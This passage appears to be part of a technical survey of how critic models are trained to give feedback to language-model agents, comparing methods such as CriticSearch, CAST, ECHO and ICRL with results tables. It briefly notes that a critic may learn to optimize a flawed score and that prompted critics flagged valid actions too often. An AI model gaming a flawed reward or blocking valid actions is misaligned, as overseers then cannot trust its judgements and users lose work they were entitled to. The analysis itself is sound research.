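Hong and colleagues prove that a fully trained critic would rank actions in the same order as their true values. The proof assumes that combining a verbal description of the present with one of the expected future has the same effect inside the model as adding the numbers that represent them. A second proof, that the policy becomes optimal, assumes that a revision never makes an action worse. The researchers admit that neither assumption is easy to guarantee. Every training run eventually collapsed to a score of zero because the model forgot how to follow the prompts for its various roles. The team stopped training before that point. Penalizing the model for drifting from its original behaviour prevented the collapse but brought little further improvement.

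### Judging searches after the attempt

A critic that reads the whole attempt can judge each action without having to predict what follows. *CriticSearch* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses such a critic to train agents that answer questions with a search engine. The critic is an ordinary language model, which the researchers don't train. After each attempt, it reads the question, every search and its results, the agent's answer and the correct answer. It then marks each search as good or bad, depending on whether the search led towards useful information.

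The good searches in an attempt share one unit of credit. If two of four searches are good, each of those gets 0.5 and the others get 0. The training algorithm combines this credit, C, with GRPO's usual advantage for the whole attempt, A:

advantage of a search = αC + (1 − α)A

The researchers found that α = 0.25 worked best. Suppose one of five attempts at a question succeeds, and all five follow the required format. GRPO gives each failed attempt an advantage of −0.5. In a failed attempt, a good search that received half the credit then has an advantage of 0.125 − 0.375 = −0.25, while a bad search has an advantage of −0.375. Training still discourages the good search, but less strongly than the bad one. Even if it were the only good search in the attempt, its advantage would be −0.125.

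The critic has more influence when all five attempts fail in the same way, because GRPO's advantages are then all zero. The critic still gives each good search a positive advantage, so the policy can learn to search better before it finds an answer.

On four sets of questions that require several facts, a 7B model rewarded only for its final answers got an average of 35.3% exactly right. Adding the critic's marks raised this to 38.4%, and a 3B model improved from 31.0% to 34.3%. Training with only final-answer rewards collapsed after about 400 steps, while the version with the critic kept improving.

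When Zhang and colleagues hid the correct answer from the critic, the 7B model scored 36.6%, so seeing the rest of the attempt helped even without the answer. Most of the remaining difference comes from Bamboogle, a set of only 125 questions. The paper reports that a larger, 30B critic produced better average results, but this holds only for the 3B policy. The 7B policy's average fell from 38.4% to 37.7% because a drop on Bamboogle outweighed small gains on the other three sets.

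The researchers compared the marks with human judgements of the searches in 20 attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro's marks matched the human judgements about 80% of the time. The 7B critic did about as well as a method that estimates each search's value by running many extra attempts, which takes far more compute. Marking every search in a successful attempt as good and every other search as bad matched the human judgements least.

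CriticSearch judges a search by whether it turned out to be useful. Hindsight makes it easier to see what happened, but it can be unfair to a sensible search that by chance found nothing. Judging this way works well for assigning credit over thousands of attempts but poorly for advising an agent during a task. The critic can't give such advice anyway, because it relies on the correct answer and later results, which aren't available yet. Zhang and colleagues tested the method only on attempts with at most four searches, where none of the agent's actions were irreversible.

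### Checking a tool call before it runs

A customer service agent needs a critic that can object to a refund before the agent sends it. *CAST* (Saeidi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains such a critic for τ-bench and related tasks. It uses only supervised fine-tuning and leaves reinforcement learning to future work.

First, Qwen3-32B attempts 500 retail tasks five times each. A team of language model agents then labels every action in these attempts and explains each label. An action counts as valid if it doesn't rely on made-up information, breaks no task rules and uses the right tool. The labelling agents can see the correct sequence of actions, but the critic learns to reproduce their labels and explanations using only the information Qwen3-32B had when it acted. Finally, the critic checks Qwen3-32B's actions during new attempts, and a smaller model learns to imitate the successful attempts.

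The critic thus learns from labels made with hindsight, but it doesn't predict consequences. An action that breaks no rule and uses the right tool could pass all three checks and still make a better option unavailable. The labelling agents' extra information also causes a problem because, as Saeidi and colleagues point out, what the agent can see is often not enough to decide whether an action is valid. In those cases the critic can only learn to guess, and to explain its guess with reasons it couldn't have known to be true.

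The table shows how Qwen3-32B performed with different critics checking its actions. The figures are the average percentages of tasks it completed in a single try and in all four tries.

| Critic | One try | All four tries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 11.5 |
| GPT-4.1, prompted only | 22.8 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3-235B, prompted only | 24.1 | 3.4 |
| CAST 4B | 31.8 | 15.9 |
| CAST 8B | 30.4 | 19.5 |

The prompted critics made the agent worse because they objected too often. GPT-4.1 flagged about two thirds of the valid actions, which caused needless revisions. The CAST critics flagged 18% and 15% of valid actions. Even at 15%, an attempt with 20 valid actions would have only a 4% chance of drawing no objection if the errors were independent. These objections do less harm than this suggests, because the agent can keep its original action. The trained critics didn't raise the chance of success in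 a single try, but they made the agent more consistent.

Results for the smaller policies were mixed. The 8B policy completed 14.8% of retail tasks in all four tries, compared with 12.2% for a model trained to imitate successful attempts, a difference of three tasks out of about 115. The 4B policy completed 16.5%, but only 9.6% when the researchers paired it with its own critic.

All the training used retail tasks. On airline tasks, the 4B policy's success rate in a single try fell from 32.5% before training to 19.0% after, and adding the critic raised it only to 27.5%. The 8B policy alone also got worse on airline tasks, falling from 13.5% to 9.5%, but it reached 20.5% with the critic. On telecom tasks, the 8B policy and critic together solved 27.8% of tasks in all four tries, up from 5.6% for the untrained model, though the test has only 18 tasks. For the 8B models, the critic's skill carried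 over to new kinds of customer service better than the policy's.

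## Training critics on whole failed attempts

CAST's critic has to flag a mistake before the agent acts. A critic can also read the whole trajectory after an attempt fails and write advice for another try. The critic then receives a revision reward, but the agent has to start again because it can't edit its old attempt the way a policy edits a program. This requires an environment that the developer can reset.

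*Retroformer* (2023), an early example, describes an untrained model that reflected on a failed attempt by restating the failed actions as its next plan. The paper trained the reflecting model with reinforcement learning and left the acting model unchanged, as CTRL later did for code. Success rates rose by 36% on ALFWorld with three retries, but by only 4% on WebShop. Newer methods also train the acting model, so that it learns to succeed without a retry.

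### One cycle of ECHO

Suppose an agent in WebShop scores 0.75 because it buys blackout shades that meet every requirement except size. ECHO, the method in *No More Stale Feedback*, would use this attempt as follows.

1. The critic reads the task, the trajectory, the official score and the scoring rules. It writes eight separate critiques, each with at most two short suggestions, such as selecting every requested option before buying.
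2. For each critique, the policy makes a fresh attempt from the start. It sees the task and the critique, but not the record of its first attempt.
3. The environment scores the eight new attempts.
4. GRPO compares the eight scores to update the policy, and compares eight rewards based on the same scores to update the critic.

The policy and the critic are separate models that start from the same Qwen model. Each critique is followed by only one new attempt, so its reward depends partly on luck, as in CTRL. The policy's update has another source of noise, since one attempt may outscore the others only because it was given a better critique.

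The critic's reward is

ln[(1 − s_before + 0.1) / (1 − s_after + 0.1)]

where s_before and s_after are the scores of the first attempt and the new one. The smoothing constant of 0.1 keeps the reward finite when the new score is perfect. A rise from 0.10 to 0.15 earns ln(1.00/0.95) = 0.05, while a rise from 0.90 to 0.95 earns ln(0.20/0.15) = 0.29. A fall from 0.95 to 0.90 costs the same 0.29. The researchers chose this shape because the last flaws in a nearly perfect attempt are hard to find, and a plain difference in scores would pay the critic no more for finding them.

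GRPO cancels part of this effect. All eight critiques concern the same first attempt, so s_before adds the same amount to every reward and disappears when GRPO subtracts the average. The logarithm matters only when the new scores take at least three values, so it makes no difference in ALFWorld, where every attempt scores 0 or 1. If three critiques led to scores of 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0, rewarding the plain difference would give them advantages of −1.39, +0.46 and +0.93, while the logarithm would give −1.31, +0.18 and +1.12. The logarithm therefore teaches the critic a stronger preference for advice that produces a perfect attempt over advice that produces a nearly perfect one.

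### ECHO's results

The table compares ECHO with GRPO and with a version of ECHO in which only the policy learns. DeepSearch contains questions that take several searches to answer. The scores are out of 100.

| Model and training | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop | DeepSearch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 87.50 | 79.14 | 82.37 | 33.25 | 70.57 |
| Qwen3-4B, ECHO with frozen critic | 85.75 | 68.58 | 83.60 | 40.25 | 69.55 |
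| Qwen3-4B, ECHO | 91.25 | 82.88 | 90.03 | 47.25 | 77.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 89.50 | 81.24 | 83.55 | 42.25 | 74.14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ECHO with frozen critic | 92.50 | 72.19 | 84.99 | 42.50 | 73.05 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ECHO | 93.75 | 85.63 | 89.97 | 46.75 | 79.03 |

ECHO beats GRPO on every task, by 7.3 points on average with the 4B model and 4.9 with the 7B model. Nearly half of the 4B model's total gain comes from DeepSearch.

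The logarithmic reward accounts for a good part of the improvement. When the researchers rewarded the plain difference in scores instead, the 4B model fell to 86.69 on WebShop and to 78.55 on ScienceWorld, slightly below GRPO. According to the paper, the logarithm should help more on WebShop because the policy gets closer to a perfect score there. That holds for the 7B model, but the 4B model lost more on ScienceWorld without the logarithm.

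### Whether a critic goes out of date

As a policy learns, it stops making some mistakes, and its remaining failures have different causes. A critic that learned to help an early policy may give advice that the policy no longer needs. To look for this change, the ECHO researchers saved three versions of the 4B policy from each of three phases of training and ran them all on the same test tasks. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a short diagnosis of every failure. They then used an embedding model, which converts similar texts into similar lists of numbers, to place the diagnoses on a two-dimensional map.

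On WebShop and DeepSearch, the failures from each phase formed fairly compact clusters, and their centres moved during training. On ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, the failures were more scattered and overlapped between phases, but they still shifted. Maps of this kind distort distances, so they can't show how large the change was. A policy's failures also almost inevitably change somewhat as it improves, and such a change doesn't show that the old critic's advice stops working.

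On ScienceWorld, the 4B policy trained with a frozen critic scored 10.6 points below GRPO, which uses no critic. The researchers suggest that the policy followed irrelevant advice too closely. In ECHO, every attempt that updates the policy begins with a critique, so poor critiques can disrupt all of its training.

But the frozen critic seems to have been the untrained starting model, which had never been rewarded for useful advice, so we can't tell from its results whether its advice went out of date or was poor from the beginning. The WebShop training curves are weak evidence that it went out of date, because the version with the frozen critic did well early and fell behind later. A better test would train a critic for a while, freeze it, and then compare it with one that kept learning.

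The critic's advice became more specific during training. Gemini classified 62% of the early WebShop critiques as general guidance and 13% as pointing to a precise error. Late in training, the figures were 9% and 42%, even though the critic's prompt asks for high-level suggestions throughout. The policy also became better at using the advice. The share of its new attempts that fixed the problem named in the critique rose from about 75% early in training to 95% by the end.

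This second change is another reason to keep training the critic. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) points out that a policy may become able to follow advice that was once too difficult for it. For tasks without checkable answers, the paper alternates between training the two models. It first trains the critic to help the current policy, then uses DPO to train the policy on revisions made with the new critic's help.

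A critic that only gives scores may stay useful for longer than one that gives advice, because useful advice depends on what the policy still gets wrong, while the correctness of an answer doesn't depend on the policy. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) used a frozen critic of this kind as the reward for training a policy and measured how well it ranked correct answers above wrong ones. Its accuracy showed no significant trend over 310 training steps in any run that stayed healthy. It declined in a run where the policy almost stopped finishing its answers, which the paper attributes to the text being unfamiliar to the critic.

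### Learning to succeed without the advice

ECHO trains its policy with a critique in the prompt, but a deployed agent often has nobody to tell it what went wrong last time. In *ICRL*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) try to train a model to succeed without advice on tasks it can already do with advice. The same language model acts and criticises, with a different prompt for each role. The model makes eight separate attempts at each task. After a failed attempt, it reads the trajectory and its reward, writes a few tips, and tries once more from the start.

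The critique earns 1 if the new attempt succeeds, and otherwise earns the change in score from the first attempt. If the first purchase in WebShop scored 0.75, a critique that leads to a perfect purchase earns 1, while one that leads to a score of 0.9 earns 0.15. GRPO compares attempts only with other attempts and critiques only with other critiques, because their rewards measure different things.

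To remove the dependence on advice, Lin and colleagues delete the critique from the prompt and train the policy on the new attempt as if it had seen only the task. They multiply the update for each word by

w = p(word | task, earlier words) / p(word | task, critique, earlier words)

with an upper limit of 2. Suppose an agent failed to cool an apple because it kept using the sink, and the critique recommends the fridge. With the critique, the model goes to the fridge with probability 0.9, and without it with probability 0.3. The word "fridge" then gets a weight of 0.33. Words that are equally likely either way, such as "go to", keep a weight of 1. The critique has made trips to the fridge three times as common as they would be in unaided attempts, and the weight cancels the excess.

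The policy learns least from the words that the advice changed most. If the unaided model had gone to the fridge only 0.9% of the time, the weight would be 0.01 and the policy would learn almost nothing from that step. But each word has its own weight. Once the agent is at the fridge with the apple, cooling it may be the obvious next action with or without advice, so those words would get nearly full weight. The policy therefore quickly learns what to do in situations it would rarely have reached alone, but learns the unlikely step that leads there more slowly. A full correction would also multiply each word's weight by the ratios of all the earlier words, which would leave very little to learn from a long attempt.

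The weights started below 1 and rose steadily during training on ALFWorld, which suggests that the policy was learning to make the advised choices by itself. Removing the weights lowered the average over four groups of tasks from 69.8 to 67.8. Comparing attempts and critiques in one group instead of two lowered it from 69.8 to 68.4.

In one ALFWorld task, the agent has to put a hot potato in the fridge. An agent trained with GRPO searched countertops, cabinets and drawers without success. It considered the fridge but reasoned that the potato couldn't already be there, since the task was to put it there. The agent trained with ICRL opened the fridge, found a potato, heated it in the microwave and put it back. It did this without a critique, but one pair of attempts can't show that critique training caused the difference.

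Other methods remove the advice without these weights. *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (ERL; Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has the model write a reflection after a poor attempt and use it in a second one. If the second attempt earns any reward, the model learns by imitation to produce it from the task alone.

*R3L* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has the model identify the turn where the attempt went wrong and retry from there, instead of from the beginning, with the advice in its prompt. Training then joins the original opening to the corrected ending and leaves out the advice. Because the failed and corrected attempts share an opening, the method updates the model only on the turns after they diverge, so good early actions aren't penalized for a later mistake. Like FOCUS, the method needs points from which an agent can restart.

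### Giving more weight to unfamiliar words

*Critique-GRPO* (2025) uses the opposite weighting to ICRL. The paper developed the method mainly for mathematics and science questions, and most of its experiments use GPT-4o as a frozen critic. The policy answers a question, reads a critique, revises its answer, and learns from both versions. In good revisions, training gives extra weight to words the policy would have been unlikely to write unaided, on the theory that these contain what it most needs to learn.

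Adding this extra weight raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on eight tests from 43.95% to 47.08%. But about 70% of the increase comes from AMC23, where the policy solved seven more of only 40 problems. The effect may therefore be smaller than the increase in the average.

Each approach may suit different conditions. A good idea in a mathematical solution usually still makes sense without the critique, but an agent's action may not. For example, an agent might go straight to a drawer because the critique gave the knife's location. ICRL's weights would make the agent learn little from that choice, while extra weight on unfamiliar words would encourage it to visit the same drawer in other rooms.

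### ICRL's results

The table gives average scores for ICRL and three other methods. MATPO trains a planner and a helper agent without critiques. The version of Critique-GRPO tested here uses the model's own critiques, and Lin and colleagues describe its critic as frozen.

| Training | Qwen3-4B, agent tasks | Qwen3-8B, agent tasks | Qwen3-8B, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 49.2 | 52.8 | 68.3 |
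| MATPO | 54.1 | 55.4 | – |
| Critique-GRPO | 55.9 | 56.6 | 73.3 |
| ICRL | 57.0 | 57.8 | 75.3 |

On agent tasks, ICRL scores 7.8 points higher than GRPO with the 4B model and 5.0 points higher with the 8B model. On mathematics, it scores 7.0 points higher. Its lead over Critique-GRPO is much smaller, at 1.1, 1.2 and 2.0 points. MATPO also closes more than half of the gap between GRPO and ICRL on agent tasks, so GRPO is a fairly weak baseline.

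The mathematics results need some caution. The GRPO and Critique-GRPO scores match those in the Critique-GRPO paper on all five tests, so Lin and colleagues probably took them from there instead of training the models again. The comparison may also mix two ways of scoring. ICRL's 65.1% on the 2024 AIME must be an average over repeated attempts, because a single attempt at each of the 30 problems can't produce that score. GRPO's 50.0% and Critique-GRPO's 60.0% come from a single attempt at each problem. The AIME and AMC23 together account for almost three quarters of ICRL's lead over GRPO.

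ICRL's small lead over Critique-GRPO is weak evidence that training the critic matters, because ICRL also weights words differently and its ablations don't include a version with a frozen critic. With Qwen3-8B, the two methods tie at 90.5% on ALFWorld, and ICRL leads on WebShop by 76.0% to 73.5%.

### Better advice or another chance

A policy that gets a critique also gets a second attempt. If it succeeds half the time and its attempts are independent, two attempts give it a 75% chance of at least one success, even if the critique is useless. During training, the extra successes give it more to learn from. The critique may also contain information the policy didn't have, such as the score, the scoring rules or the location of an object.

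The number of attempts is the easiest of these to control. ECHO makes nine attempts per task in each training step, including the first, and its training took only 11% to 25% longer than GRPO's. R3L uses half of a fixed number of attempts for retries, and ERL halves the number of first attempts to allow for second ones. A large increase in sampling therefore can't explain these methods' gains.

ECHO also compared eight attempts guided by critiques with eight plain retries. The table shows how much each set's average score differed from the first attempt's score.

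| Phase of training | WebShop, plain retries | WebShop, with critiques | ScienceWorld, plain retries | ScienceWorld, with critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | +0.81 | +6.54 | +0.32 | +2.82 |
| Middle | +0.59 | +5.42 | +0.43 | +3.65 |
| Late | +0.23 | +7.54 | +0.34 | +3.78 |

Retrying without a critique should produce an average gain close to zero, since the policy is repeating what it did before. The gains with critiques therefore come from the critiques and not from picking the best of several tries. These gains also persist late in training, as the researchers hoped when they designed a critic that keeps learning.

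This control does not show why critiques help. ECHO's critic sees the official score and the scoring rules, and its prompt says to treat the score as final. The policy making a plain retry sees neither the score nor the rules. A critique could help just by telling the policy that its purchase lost points over an option, which the critic could work out from the rules. Giving the policy the score and the rules without a critique would help test this. *No More Stale Feedback* also acknowledges that the critic may learn to optimize for a flawed score.

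Critique-GRPO comes close to this comparison for single answers. In one version, the policy sees only a verdict of about seven tokens, saying whether its answer was correct, before revising it. The method also drops GRPO's penalty for drifting from the starting model, and that change alone raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score from 41.2% to 42.7%. Adding revision after the verdict raised the average to 44.6%, while adding revision after a full critique raised it to 47.1%. The verdict accounts for 2.0 of the 4.4 points gained beyond dropping the penalty. With Qwen3-8B, it accounts for 1.6 of 3.8. Giving Qwen2.5-7B the correct answer along with the verdict raised its average to only 45.3%, so explanations seem to add something that correct answers don't.

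Longer critiques weren't better. Critiques of about 2,079 tokens gave 46.0%, compared with 47.1% for critiques of about 683 tokens. Swapping "correct" and "incorrect" in the critiques made training unstable and lowered performance, so the policy was responding to the critiques' content.

*A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) separates two parts of a critique of a reasoning solution: a quotation of the faulty step and an explanation of why it is wrong. A teacher model reads the critique and rates the words of the student's solution, and the student learns from the ratings. The quotation determined where the ratings changed. Without the explanation, the correction was much weaker, and with a larger teacher it sometimes disappeared or went in the wrong direction.

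For agents, the best control experiment comes from ERL. In one version, the model writes no reflection before its second attempt and sees only the full record of its first attempt and a general instruction to do better. The tasks include FrozenLake, where the agent crosses a grid without falling into holes, and Sokoban, where it pushes boxes onto targets. The agent isn't told the rules of either game. Another task, HotpotQA, consists of questions that need facts from more than one document. The table gives average rewards for Qwen3-4B, with 1 as the maximum.

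| Training | FrozenLake | HotpotQA | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no second attempt | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| Second attempt without a reflection | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| Second attempt after a reflection | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.87 |

In Sokoban, the second attempt alone produces about two thirds of the gain. In FrozenLake, it makes the agent worse unless the model also writes a reflection. Across all three tasks and a second model, Olmo-3-7B, the average reward is 0.38 with GRPO, 0.46 with a second attempt, and 0.62 with both a second attempt and a reflection, so reflections account for about two thirds of the gain. These games may favour reflection more than most tasks, because the agent has to work out the rules from its failures. The gains are smaller on HotpotQA, where the agent has less to discover.

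### Facts from the first attempt

In ECHO and ICRL, each new attempt restarts the same task, so a critic can earn its reward by reporting what the first attempt found. In ALFWorld, for example, "the potato is in the fridge" would save the policy a long search, but the critic needs no judgement to write this, and the policy can't use it in another kitchen. ICRL prompts the critic for reusable tips and uses word weights to reduce what the policy learns from such facts, but the critic still receives the full reward for them.

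Shalev, Ding and Jamnik (2026), in *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience*, test whether a critic's advice is useful beyond the task that prompted it. Their critic reads three or five attempts at tasks of one type and writes general instructions for the policy, which stays fixed. During training, the critic's reward is the policy's average score when it repeats those tasks with the new instructions. The researchers then test the critic on types of task it never saw in training. They judge its instructions on separate tasks of the same type, so reporting details of one task, such as an object's location, wouldn't be enough. The trained critics beat an untrained one on most of the new types in ALFWorld and in MiniHack, a set of small grid games.

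As with critiques of programs, a successful retry doesn't show that the critique was true. In a sample from ICRL, an agent repeatedly tried to cool an apple with the sink. The critique correctly recommended the fridge, but also said the agent must put the apple inside and take it out again. ALFWorld has a separate action for cooling an object with the fridge, so neither step is necessary. The next attempt succeeded, and the critique earned the full reward of 1.

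*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) adds a second check for this reason. It keeps a critique for training only if the revised answer is correct and the critique meets written criteria for relevance and usefulness. This should remove vague critiques that came before a lucky retry. The advice about the apple could still pass, since most of it was useful.

### Trying out larger critics

Lin and colleagues also tested ICRL's critic separately from its training. They kept the trained 8B policy fixed, let it retry with advice from different critics, and measured its success rate.

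| Critic | ALFWorld | WebShop | Tokens per critique, ALFWorld | Tokens per critique, WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, first attempt only | 90.5 | 76.0 | – | – |
| ICRL 8B | 95.0 | 78.5 | 57 | 94 |
| OSS-20B | 95.0 | 79.0 | 922 | 975 |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.5 | 80.0 | 527 | 418 |

The trained 8B critic did about as well as critics two and a half to four times its size, with much shorter critiques. The difference in length may come partly from how length was counted. In the sample critique about the apple, the tips alone come to roughly 57 tokens and follow a much longer stretch of reasoning.

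The table lacks two useful baselines. An untrained Qwen3-8B critic would show how much training improved the advice, and a retry with no critique would show how many failures the policy fixes without advice. The three critics finish within half a point of one another on ALFWorld, which could mean they are equally good or that most of the improvement comes from trying again. In another test, Lin and colleagues gave policies up to three attempts. ICRL's policy reached 98% on ALFWorld with its critic, while a GRPO policy gained less from repeated attempts. But the two policies were trained differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the critic's contribution.

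These retries also depend on knowing that an attempt failed, because ICRL's critic runs only after a failure and receives the reward as input. In a simulator, a program supplies this information. On a real shopping site, there may be no sign that the agent bought the wrong size until the parcel arrives.

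## What transfers between single-turn and multi-turn tasks

The claim that critique skills carry over to agents can mean any of four things:

- A critic trained on single answers can also judge trajectories well.
- A model trained to judge single answers becomes a better agent.
- A method for training critics on single answers also works when the training data come from agents.
- A model trained to judge actions gives better answers to single questions.

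Evidence for one of these four is often weak evidence for the others. ICRL, for example, improved both agents and mathematics models, but Lin and colleagues trained them separately, so neither improvement required a skill to transfer from one kind of task to the other. CTRL's gains over repeated revision rounds don't support any of the four, because every round revised the same program.

### Judging trajectories after training on single answers

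In the most direct test, a judge reads the records, or trajectories, of two attempts at the same task and picks the better one. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, collected 1,171 such pairs in the benchmark Plan-RewardBench. The agents plan with tools, recover from errors, deal with tools that don't fit the request, or face requests they should refuse. About 70% of the trajectories are ordinary agent runs, and the rest contain mistakes that the researchers inserted. Generative judges and prompted general models see every pair in both orders, while scalar models score each trajectory separately. All are graded by their share of correct verdicts, so guessing gives 50%.

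| Judge | Type | Plan-RewardBench average |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | General model, prompted | 69.96 |
| INF-ORM 70B | Scalar, trained on single answers | 69.21 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | General model, prompted | 67.40 |
| RRM-32B | Generative, trained on single answers | 66.45 |
| RM-R1 32B | Generative, trained on single answers | 64.97 |

This version of RM-R1 beat INF-ORM by 2.7 points on the three single-answer benchmarks in RM-R1's own paper. On trajectories, it trails INF-ORM by 4.2 points and also scores lower than a general model one eighth of its size. The gap to the small model could be due to chance, because some of the seven groups of pairs are small, one with only 51, which gives each average a standard error of up to about 1.7 points.

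A larger problem is that Plan-RewardBench doesn't include the model from which RM-R1 started, so we can't tell whether critic training helped RM-R1 on trajectories, harmed it or made no difference. Qwen3-4B-Instruct is also a newer model, and its general training may have included more tool use. The labels are somewhat uncertain because they come from a panel of three language models. Two people who checked 291 pairs mostly agreed with each other, which is only indirect evidence that the panel was right.

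The judges' typical mistakes suggest why trajectories are hard to judge. When a user changed a request halfway through, weak judges often favoured the agent that completed the original plan. Judges also preferred agents that made unnecessary tool calls, and gave credit for "recovering" to agents that only repeated a failed call. To avoid these mistakes, a judge has to keep track of what was true at each step, which is rarely necessary when judging a finished chat reply. Accuracy was fairly stable on trajectories below 4,000 tokens, but beyond 32,000 several judges did worse than chance. Accuracy fell most steeply for judges that read both trajectories at once, probably because they had twice as much text to read.

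Some of the difficulty appears even without a sequence of actions. *ToolRM* (Agarwal, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on 1,500 pairs of responses to a single request, one with the correct tool calls and one without. In one pair, the wrong call sets the number of players to 5 instead of 6. Most of the reward models that did well on RewardBench did poorly here, while large general models with a suitable prompt all scored above 80%. So unfamiliar material must cause part of the difficulty, though the general models were also mostly much larger.

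*One Model to Critique Them All* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2025) extended this benchmark with pairs from multi-turn tasks. RM-R1 averaged about 65% on the eight single-turn groups and 38% on the multi-turn group. Claude 4 Sonnet, which had no special training as a judge, dropped from 78% to 41%. Multi-turn pairs are thus hard for judges in general, and RM-R1's training on single answers doesn't seem to be the main cause of its drop.

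Those percentages understate how often the judges are right, because a judge that compares two responses gets credit only if it is right in both orders. Random guessing would score 25%. A judge that knows the answer to 18% of the pairs and guesses on the others would score 38%, although 59% of its individual verdicts would be correct. Two scalar models scored about 60% on the same pairs, but they score each response separately, so they would get 50% by chance. The benchmark therefore doesn't show that scalar models are much better judges of multi-turn tasks.

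*CUARewardBench* (2025) provides human labels for 272 trajectories and 346 steps from agents that operate a desktop computer. General vision-language models judged them better than models specialised in computer use. One of the specialised models had been trained to judge trajectories, but only on 860 attempts at 43 tasks in the Chrome browser. Training a model to judge trajectories is evidently not enough if the tasks are too narrow, although this model also had just 7 billion parameters, while the general models had up to 106 billion.

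Choosing the better of two trajectories is also easier than deciding whether one succeeded. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) addresses judges that give failed attempts too much credit. Only 10 of the 62 attempts in its τ-bench test set succeeded, so a judge could reach 84% accuracy by rejecting them all.

Overall, judges trained on single answers evaluate trajectories better than chance but no better than good general models do. Researchers could measure what this training contributes by testing the same model on trajectories before and after it.

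### Acting after training to judge single answers

LLaVA-Critic-R1 learned only to compare pairs of answers about images. Its developers also tested it as an agent on OSWorld, which has tasks on a desktop computer, and Online-Mind2Web, which has tasks on live websites. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

| Model | OSWorld | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2.7 | 14.0 |
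| Same model after judging practice (LLaVA-Critic-R1) | 3.5 | 16.3 |
| ThinkLite-VL-7B, trained to answer questions | 0.0 | 15.3 |
| Same model after judging practice | 0.0 | 16.3 |

The gains on OSWorld and Online-Mind2Web could both be due to chance. On OSWorld, the rise from 2.7% to 3.5% amounts to three more tasks out of 369. On Online-Mind2Web, the model completed seven more tasks out of 300, a gain of 2.3 points, but the difference between two models with scores like these has a standard error of about three points.

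Scores this low are also weak evidence of skill at long tasks. The agents whose attempts make up *CUARewardBench*, all from around the same time, completed 25.9% to 50.8% of OSWorld tasks. A model that completes 3% has probably managed only a few of the easiest. Some OSWorld tasks are impossible, and an agent passes those by reporting that it can't do them.

Four reasoning models trained to answer questions about images, including ThinkLite-VL, scored 0.0 on OSWorld. In the LLaVA-Critic-R1 paper, Wang and colleagues conclude that such training takes away a model's ability to act, and that practice at judging doesn't restore it. But ThinkLite-VL did slightly better than the original Qwen model on Online-Mind2Web, so it could still act on websites. More likely, these models stopped writing commands in the format OSWorld's software expects. Reading the failed attempts would show whether this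 is right.

The small gains could also come from format. A version of the Qwen model rewarded only for format helped separate the effects of format and judging on ordinary questions, but this comparison did not include the agent tasks. ACT's better results can't show whether judging single answers helps agents, because its models practised judging actions in the same environments where they later acted. The claim that judging single answers produces better agents therefore depends on about ten extra tasks.

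### Using the same training methods on agent data

Verdict rewards seem to work well when the examples come from agents. Li, Tu and colleagues started with recorded conversations between users and tool-using agents. They cut each conversation just before a message from the agent and had five models write that message. A program compared each model's tool calls with the recorded ones. A call to the wrong tool scores 0, and a call to the right tool scores the share of its arguments that match. If an agent searches for a flight with the right origin, destination and date but the wrong cabin class, its call scores 0.75.

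The judge compares two of these messages and receives a verdict reward for picking the one with the higher score. This training is almost the same as RM-R1's reinforcement learning stage, but uses different data. The researchers first tried training a judge to score one message at a time, but it learned to reproduce the overall distribution of scores instead of analysing the messages.

After training on about 30,000 pairs, Qwen3-4B-Thinking improved from 33.5% to 52.1% on the multi-turn pairs. Three other small Qwen models gained 12 to 14 points. Each comparison uses the same model before and after training, so differences between starting models can't explain the gains. The benchmark labels multi-turn attempts by their effects and responses, whereas the training labels came from matching tool calls, so the judges had learned more than the matching rule. But some of the improvement may come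 from judging more consistently when the two responses swap places. Training another model on the same number of chat or mathematics pairs would show how much the agent data mattered.

Training improved the critiques less than the verdicts. When a 4B policy revised its tool calls after reading a critique, the untrained critic raised the policy's accuracy by 9.4 points over its score without a critic, and the trained critic raised it by 11.4. Training therefore added only two points, although it also cut the critic's average output from 3,211 tokens to 1,111.

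A model that judges web actions well on a benchmark can still fail to help an agent. In WebPRMBench, the judge must pick the preferred action out of five, so a random choice is right 20% of the time. The best judge in *From Trajectories to Grounded Preferences* (2026), a 9B model trained on preferences drawn from agents' trajectories, was right 68.3% of the time. When judges of this kind guided other models on simulated websites, they raised the average success rate. But on GitLab, a site for managing code, guidance lowered GPT-4o's success rate from 56.3% to 41.2%. The paper suggests that the guidance transferred poorly because GitLab differs too much from the consumer websites in the training data.

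Such judges may fall short partly because they lack a prediction of what each action will do. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) tests this by training judges from the same starting model, on the same data and labels, and varying only whether they see a predicted next page for each action. The judges that saw predictions ranked actions better. This fits the argument against transfer, because a model trained to critique finished answers gets no practice at predicting the next page.

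ACT also gives a verdict reward for picking the expert's action over the model's own. Its latest results include a second model family and a comparison with equal amounts of training. With Olmo-3-7B, adding the judging stage to imitation and reinforcement learning raised the ScienceWorld score from 12.4 to 21.7 and ALFWorld success in unseen rooms from 77.1% to 83.8%, but WebShop success only from 23.4% to 24.1%. With Qwen3-8B, the researchers replaced the judging stage with an equally long extra stage of reinforcement learning at the end. The ScienceWorld score fell from 30.5 to 20.1, compared with 34.6 for the version with judging. Extra reinforcement learning clearly can't account for ACT's gains, but it is a weak baseline because it left the agent worse than stopping early would have.

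Comparing actions seems to help even without a verdict reward. Training Qwen3-8B with DPO on the same pairs, while keeping the later stages, produced more than half of ACT's gain on WebShop, about three quarters of it on ScienceWorld, and none of it on ALFWorld.

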